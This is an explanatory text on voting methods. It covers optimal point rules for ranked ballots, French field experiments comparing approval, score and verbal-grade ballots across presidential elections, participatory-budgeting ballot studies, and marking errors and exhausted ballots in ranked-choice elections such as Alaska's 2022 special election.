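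In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) describe the best rule for rankings if voters' utilities are independent and no candidate starts with an advantage. Each rank should earn points equal to the average utility of a candidate in that position. If utilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the averages for three candidates are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The steps between them are equal, as Borda guessed, so under this assumption the Borda count is best on average, even though its utilitarian distortion is unlimited.

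The best points depend on the assumptions made about utilities. If utilities follow an exponential distribution, in which high values are rare, the gap between a voter's first and second choices is twice the gap between the second and third, so the best points are 3, 1 and 0. B still wins the first electorate, with 150 points to C's 130 and A's 120.

Armstrong and Mattei measure a rule's success by its normalized gain, which is 0% if the rule does no better than choosing a candidate at random and 100% if it always elects the candidate with the highest total utility. In a large electorate, the gain equals the correlation between the points a voter gives to candidates and that voter's utilities for them, with both measured from the voter's own average. The table shows this gain for honest voters whose utilities are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1.

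| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 75% | 65% | 50% |
| Approval voting, with the line at 0.5 | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Borda count | 87% | 91% | 95% |
| Score voting, 0 to 10 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

As the number of candidates grows, single-mark ballots become less useful, while rankings become more useful because each position gives more information about the voter's utility for that candidate. Approval voting matches the Borda count with three candidates if all voters use the same utility cutoff for approval. Score voting does best because the model assumes that honest scores equal voters' utilities, apart from rounding.

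The percentages make the differences look larger than they are, because with many independent voters all the candidates have nearly the same average utility. In an election with 10,000 voters and three candidates, a winner picked at random has an expected average utility of 0.5, and the best candidate about 0.5024. Even the plurality winner has about 0.5018, roughly 0.0006 less than the best candidate.

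Armstrong and Mattei acknowledge that real voters' opinions aren't independent, and they also simulated elections with 100 voters and 20 candidates placed at random positions in a space. In a cube-shaped space, the Borda count did almost as well as the best set of points per rank they could find by computer search. Rules that drew the winner by lottery, with chances proportional to points, produced much smaller gains than rules without chance, so the lotteries that improve the worst case can make the average result worse.

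The best rule also depends on what we want to maximise. Armstrong and Mattei find that if we care only about the worst-off voter, the best rule for a large electorate gives close to 1 point for every position except last, so the candidate with the fewest last places wins. In the first electorate that is B, whom nobody ranks last.

Because the hundred voters fall into three camps, the losses are much larger than in the model with independent voters, though still well below the worst cases. In the first electorate, the Borda count elects the best candidate, who is 1.64 times as good as the plurality winner and 1.74 times as good as the instant-runoff winner. In the second, instant-runoff voting elects the best candidate, who is 1.44 times as good as the plurality winner and 1.77 times as good as the Borda winner.

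## How voters use the ballots in experiments and elections

Real voters may exaggerate, leave names blank or ignore most of a scale, so researchers have tested the ballots on people choosing between real candidates. A French project called Voter Autrement ("voting differently") has done this at presidential elections since 2002. In its main experiments, people who have just voted go to an experimental polling station and anonymously fill in other types of ballot, which do not affect the election.

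On April 22, 2012, 2,340 of the 4,319 people who voted at five polling stations took part in the experiment. Each participant filled in an approval ballot and a score ballot. Scores ranged from 0 to 2 in Saint-Étienne, −1 to 1 in Louvigny, near Caen, and 0 to 20 in Strasbourg. French schools mark pupils from 0 to 20, so voters already knew that scale.

The participants weren't typical of France, so the researchers weighted the ballots of the 1,294 people who gave a usable answer about their official vote. The table shows each candidate's rank in the official first round and in the weighted results.

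| Candidate | Official | Approval | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollande | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sarkozy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Le Pen | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Mélenchon | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Bayrou | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Joly | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Dupont-Aignan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Poutou | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Arthaud | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Cheminade | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

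François Hollande, who became president, came first on every type of ballot. The candidates whose rank changed most were François Bayrou, a centrist, who rose from fifth to second or third, and Marine Le Pen, of the far right, who fell from third to between fifth and eighth.

*Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2014) calls candidates like Bayrou "inclusive", because many voters like them at least a little, and candidates like Le Pen "exclusive", because voters feel strongly for or against them. Bayrou's position was similar to B's in the first electorate of the hundred-voter example. Participants approved 2.58 candidates on average, so an inclusive candidate could win approval from people who would have given a single mark to someone else. Strategic voting in the official first round also seems to have helped the exclusive candidates.

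The ranks exaggerate some of these differences. Under approval voting, Sarkozy had about 40% and Bayrou and Mélenchon about 39% each, so a slightly different sample could have put the three in another order.

Few voters contradicted themselves between their two ballots, for example by approving X and not Y but giving Y the higher score. This happened on 3.8% of ballots with the 0 to 2 scale, 3.4% with −1 to 1, and 8.9% with 0 to 20. Voters have more chances to contradict themselves on the longest scale, and most of the contradictions were small.

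### Negative grades

The three-step scales 0 to 2 and −1 to 1 differ only by 1 at each grade. If voters simply shifted their grades down by one on the second scale, score voting would rank the candidates the same way on both. But Le Pen came fifth on one scale and eighth on the other. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) added 1 to the grades from Louvigny, where voters used the −1 to 1 scale, and found an average grade of 0.82, compared with 0.56 in Saint-Étienne, where voters used 0 to 2.

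Blanks explain part of the difference. Officials counted a blank as 0, which is the lowest grade on the 0 to 2 scale but the middle grade on the −1 to 1 scale. After adding 1 to the −1 to 1 grades so that both scales start at zero, the average grade of Jacques Cheminade, whom few voters knew, was 13% of Hollande's on the 0 to 2 scale and 45% on the −1 to 1 scale. But blanks can't explain why the share of voters giving Eva Joly, the Green candidate, the top grade rose from 8% to 20%.

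Voters also seem to have treated a positive grade as a sign of support. On the scale from −1 to 1, which has only one positive grade, 73% of voters gave that grade to everyone they had approved. On the scale from 0 to 2, 53% gave the middle grade to at least one candidate they had approved. But Le Pen's opponents were willing to give her the lowest grade whatever its label. If the top grade in Louvigny had been worth more than 1, Le Pen's strong support would have counted for more, but the grade would have needed to be worth about 7.5 for her to overtake all the minor candidates.

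Voters in different cities used different scales in 2012, which weakened the comparison. In 2017 the researchers assigned scales at random within the same polling stations. They also counted every blank as the lowest grade and told voters so. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) reports the results from 1,016 ballots in Strasbourg. The table shows average grades for some of the candidates, with 1 added to grades on the scales that start at −1.

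| Candidate | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 3 | −1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mélenchon | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 1.79 |
| Hamon | 1.09 | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.74 |
| Macron | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Fillon | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Le Pen | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Dupont-Aignan | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Asselineau | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Cheminade | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

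The last three are minor candidates, and a scale with a negative grade helped them even though blanks no longer did. Many voters who didn't approve of these candidates gave them the lowest grade when it was 0, but gave them a 0 instead when the lowest grade was −1. Le Pen's average hardly changed, so she lost ground to the minor candidates.

On the three-step scales, the negative grade also changed the leader from Mélenchon to Hamon. Only about 250 people used each scale, so this may be chance, and Mélenchon led on both four-step scales. But the effect on minor candidates is clear enough that the choice of labels could decide a close race. Adding a constant to every number on an interval scale loses no information, but the experiments show that it can still change what voters write.

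### How much of the scale voters use

In theory, a strategic voter in a large election gives only the highest and lowest scores. A 2017 experiment in Hérouville-Saint-Clair, Normandy, tested this with 661 voters, who each filled in an approval ballot and a score ballot with a scale of either 0 to 3 or 0 to 5.

| How voters used the scale | 0 to 3 | 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the highest and lowest grades, for all candidates | 11.7% | 4.5% |
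| Only the highest and lowest grades, for the five main candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Both the highest and the lowest grade at least once | 83.5% | 65.0% |

The second row is the better test of strategy, because a strategic voter can safely give a middle grade to a candidate with no chance of winning. But it can also include honest voters, since someone who loves one candidate and can't stand the others would use only the ends of the scale.

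About a third of the voters with the longer scale didn't use its whole range, usually because they gave nobody a 5. This weakened their votes, because they put fewer points between candidates than they could have. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon consider this a drawback of longer scales, because voters who prefer to express a considered opinion have less influence than those who exaggerate. Sylvain Spinelli, who heads a French association for score voting, sees it as a kind of partial abstention that voters are free to choose.

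A voter who won't give even the best available candidate a 5 seems to be scoring on a fixed scale, which rated ballots need to escape Arrow's theorem. The experiment suggests that some voters use such a scale, though those who used the whole range may have stretched their scores to fit the candidates.

The length of the scale had less effect on the results than on individual ballots. In Hérouville, 48% of voters approved of Macron, and his average grade was 48% of the maximum on the 0 to 3 scale and 45% on the 0 to 5 scale. On the longer scale, the share of voters giving him a middle grade rose from 44% to 73% among those who approved of him, which lowered his average, and from 40% to 45% among those who didn't, which largely offset the drop. Little-known candidates gained slightly from the longer scale because few people approved of them. François Asselineau's average, for example, rose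 from 6% of the maximum to 9%.

The 2012 ballots suggest that very long scales offer more precision than voters want. On the 0 to 20 scale, 42% of grades were 0, and about two-thirds were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues think nine levels would suit most voters better. Three levels may be too few, because on almost a third of consistent ballots with three-level scales, the voter gave the same grade to a candidate they had approved and one they hadn't. This happened on only 9% of consistent ballots with the 0 to 20 scale.

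### Verbal grades

On April 10, 2022, 933 voters at two Strasbourg polling stations tried the approval ballot and one of two others, assigned at random. One used scores from −1 to 4, and the other used six verbal grades from "very good" to "to reject". The table gives results from Igersheim (2022), in *Voter Autrement 2022, Protocole In Situ Strasbourg*, for five of the twelve candidates.

| Candidate | Official vote at the two stations | Approval | Rank by scores | Rank by majority judgment |
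|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mélenchon | 41.9% | 63% | 1 | 1 |
| Macron | 25.8% | 38% | 3 | 4 |
| Le Pen | 9.5% | 10% | 10 | 11 |
| Jadot | 6.8% | 45% | 2 | 2 |
| Hidalgo | 1.8% | 26% | 5 | 3 |

Mélenchon won on all the new ballots, as he had in the official vote there. Yannick Jadot, the Green candidate, came fourth in the official vote but second on each of the new ballots. Le Pen came third in the official vote but between ninth and eleventh on the new ballots, and 77% of those who used verbal grades marked her "to reject". These differences partly reflect who took part, because the official figures cover all 1,909 voters and fewer than half of them joined the experiment.

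Anne Hidalgo, the Socialist candidate, finished ahead of Macron under majority judgment, although his total on the score ballot was 411 to her 298. Both had a median grade of "insufficient", narrowly missing "passable". Of the 421 voters with verbal grades, 207 rated Macron at least "passable". If four more had done so, his median would have risen to "passable" and put him ahead of Hidalgo. Under score voting, raising a grade by one step on four ballots would have added only four points to his total.

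Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2024), in *Élection présidentielle 2022*, also warn that majority judgment's results can jump in this way. This is a drawback of using the median, which resists exaggeration but makes the result depend heavily on the few voters near the middle.

*How People Understand Voting Rules* (Baujard, Brunetti and colleagues, 2024) found no sign that grading in shared words encourages people to judge candidates instead of using grades tactically, as Balinski and Laraki had hoped it would. Participants used the extreme grades as much under majority judgment as under score voting. A sizable group didn't understand how majority judgment combines the grades, and those who understood the rule better used the extreme grades more. Instructions that explain the median well might therefore make voters more strategic.

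Majority judgment differs from score voting both in its labels and in how officials count the grades. In *Votare Altrimenti 2022*, Marsilio (2026) describes a survey before Italy's 2022 general election that tested the effect of the labels separately from the counting method. The 1,021 respondents, chosen to match Italy's adults by region, age and gender, filled in approval, ranked and rated ballots. For one of the rated ballots, Marsilio randomly assigned either verbal or neutral labels, so any difference between those groups should come from the words.

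### A representative sample

In April 2022 the French project also recruited 1,972 people through an online polling company, in proportions meant to represent the population, because volunteers at a few polling stations can't show who would have won nationally. *The Voter Autrement Survey Experiment during the 2022 French Presidential Election*, by Lebon, Baujard and colleagues, reports that everyone used an approval ballot first. Then 1,002 people scored the candidates from −1 to 4, and 970 gave them verbal grades from "to reject" to "excellent". The researchers removed anyone who finished in under three minutes.

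Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon found that Macron would have won under all three systems, as he did in the real election. Under two of the three, the order of the candidates stayed fairly close to the official one. Changes had usually been much larger in earlier French experiments.

They attribute this to a change in how French voters see the candidates. That is plausible because Le Pen had spent a decade trying to soften her party's image. But the sample had also changed, from mostly left-leaning volunteers to a panel that included more of Le Pen's supporters. Without a similar panel from 2012 or 2017, it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. The older finding that new ballots push exclusive candidates far down the order therefore looks less secure, at least as a prediction about French elections.

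### Volunteers and weights

In 2012, 41% of the participants who reported their official vote said it was for Hollande. His share was 33% at those polling stations and 29% in France as a whole. Weighting corrects such imbalances by counting some ballots more than others. In Strasbourg, a Le Pen voter's ballot counted 4.67 times and a Joly voter's 0.29 times, so one Le Pen voter counted as much as 16 Joly voters.

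This gives each candidate's supporters the right share of the sample, but it assumes that the supporters who took part resemble those who didn't. The few Le Pen voters who stop to help with a university experiment in Strasbourg represent millions of others, but they may be unusually open to other candidates or unusually interested in voting systems.

A larger sample can still be biased if people choose whether to join. The 2017 French experiment had 6,358 participants at polling stations and 37,739 online, and an open online version in 2022 had 2,308. The researchers recruited online participants through social networks and mailing lists, and *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (2024) describes them as heavily biased towards the left. Weighting the responses can change the winner. In one 2017 test of ranked ballots, Mélenchon beat every other candidate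 head to head in the raw data, but Macron won under every rule after weighting.

Self-selection matters less for the experiments on scales. In 2017 the researchers assigned the scales at random, so the people who could give a −1 differed only by chance from those who couldn't. The difference in their grades is therefore good evidence that the label had an effect, even if its size would differ in the whole population.

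### Votes without consequences

Participants in these experiments could not change who became president, so they had little reason to vote strategically. Because nothing is at stake in their survey on second choices for party lists, Delemazure and colleagues treat the list a participant ranks first as the true favorite. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon expect that if France adopted score voting, parties and the media would explain how to get the most from a ballot, and more voters would do so.

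Other evidence suggests that many voters would still vote honestly. *Not-so-strategic voters* (Baujard and Lebon, 2022) uses the 2017 experiment to estimate that less than 7% of votes were both strategic and insincere. Voters who had to choose between expressing an opinion and influencing the result were twice as likely to choose expression. However, a small group of strategic voters can decide a close election, and many elections are won by a margin of less than 7%.

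Approval voting allows a rough comparison between experiments and elections with real consequences. Participants in a 2022 experiment in Strasbourg approved an average of 2.8 of the 12 candidates, while voters in St. Louis's 2021 mayoral primary approved about 1.6 of the four. The difference may be due to the number of candidates rather than the stakes, but it would be risky to assume that voters in a real election would approve as many candidates as the French volunteers did.

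Candidates would adapt too, which an experiment run alongside the existing system can't measure. In France, a candidate can reach the second round with only about a fifth of the votes, even after antagonizing everyone else. If voters could give low grades to candidates they disliked, antagonizing them would do a candidate more harm, and Le Pen or Mélenchon might have campaigned differently.

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing stakes by using ballots from a real election, but these contain only what voters could report on them. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, used Alaska's ranked ballots to estimate who would have won under approval voting and STAR. Peltola would probably still have won under approval voting, though this was far from certain, and Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR. Clelland had to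 assume how many candidates voters would approve and what scores they would give, because the rankings don't show either.

### Which ballot voters prefer

After voting in Strasbourg in 2022, participants said which ballot they liked best.

| Answer | Tried approval and scores | Tried approval and verbal grades |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred approval | 26% | 25.6% |
| Preferred the scores or verbal grades | 25.5% | 26.6% |
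| Liked both new ballots | 26% | 24% |
| Preferred the official ballot | 14% | 17.4% |
| Liked neither new ballot | 8.5% | 6.2% |

About three-quarters of each group liked at least one of the new ballots, but approval, scores and verbal grades were almost equally popular. Support for change was probably lower among voters as a whole, because people who were happy with the official ballot had less reason to take part. The near tie between the new ballots is harder to explain by who chose to take part.

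In earlier French experiments, people tended to prefer rated ballots to approval ballots, longer scales to shorter ones (up to a point), and scales with negative grades to scales without them. Baujard and Laslier (2025), in *Citizen Participation in Experiments on Voting Rules*, say that participants led researchers to pay more attention to how much voters value expressing themselves. But voters' preferences don't settle which ballot to use, because negative grades also help little-known candidates, and voters who try a ballot once may not notice this effect.

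### How much effort the ballots take

Participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which local projects a city should fund, provides evidence about a wider range of ballots. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, had 1,800 people vote in four simulated elections with six kinds of ballot. These included approving a fixed number of projects, ranking them, scoring them and choosing a set that fitted the budget. Approving a fixed number gave people the best experience.

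This supports the earlier claim that crosses are easier than numbers, at least when voters can mark several crosses. But the task differs from voting in a presidential election, because voters have to learn about unfamiliar projects and think about their costs.

The study found that the choice of ballot matters more under some counting rules than others. If officials fund the most popular projects in order until the money runs out, different ballots can lead to quite different sets of projects. The results varied much less under the method of equal shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds projects whose supporters can jointly pay for them. A city that is unsure which ballot to use could therefore choose a counting rule that makes the outcome depend less on the ballot.

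Real budget votes suggest that people will put up with some complexity. In *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, Gelauff and Goel (2024) studied votes from more than 150 local processes that used approval, ranking or "knapsack" ballots, on which voters choose projects within the budget. Ballots with more projects took longer to complete, but voters weren't more likely to abandon them. In most elections where the study compared approval and knapsack ballots, voters picked more expensive projects on the approval ballots. The knapsack ballot made voters consider each project's cost, so the type of ballot affected what they chose as well as how they reported it.

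### Mistakes and exhausted ballots

Ranked ballots give voters more ways to make a mistake. *Ballot Marking Errors in Ranked-Choice Voting* (Pettigrew and Radley, 2023) examined records of millions of American ballots. In a typical ranked race, 4.8% of voters marked the ballot improperly, for example by skipping a rank or giving two candidates the same rank. Officials were about ten times as likely to reject a vote because of an improper mark in ranked races as in races without ranking.

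Most of these mistakes don't cause a vote to be rejected. Rejections are so rare in single-mark races that ten times as many can still be a small share of the total. The result still confirms that a single mark is harder to spoil, and it gives officials a reason to use lenient rules.

A valid ranked ballot can also be exhausted, meaning that every candidate on it has lost before the final round. Burnett and Kogan (2015) studied more than 600,000 ballots from four American local elections and found that between 9.6% and 27.1% were exhausted, depending on the election. None of the four winners had a majority of all the votes cast. Voters could rank only three candidates, so some ballots would have been exhausted even if voters had wanted to rank everyone.

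Exhausted ballots can matter in a close race. In Alaska's 2022 special election, Begich was eliminated with 53,810 votes, of which 15,467 went to Peltola and 27,053 to Palin. The other 11,290 had no usable next choice. These were 21% of Begich's votes and about 6% of all ballots in that round, and they were more than twice Peltola's winning margin of 5,240. But if these voters had split between Peltola and Palin as Begich's other supporters did, Peltola's lead would have shrunk by only about 3,100 votes, and she would still have won.

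We can't tell from the ballots how many of the 11,290 were confused, how many disliked both finalists equally and how many refused to help either. On a single-mark ballot, none of Begich's 53,810 supporters could have influenced the choice between Peltola and Palin without abandoning Begich. Ranking let 42,520 of them put Begich first and still have a say in that choice. A second round would have offered all of them the same chance, but they would have had to vote again.
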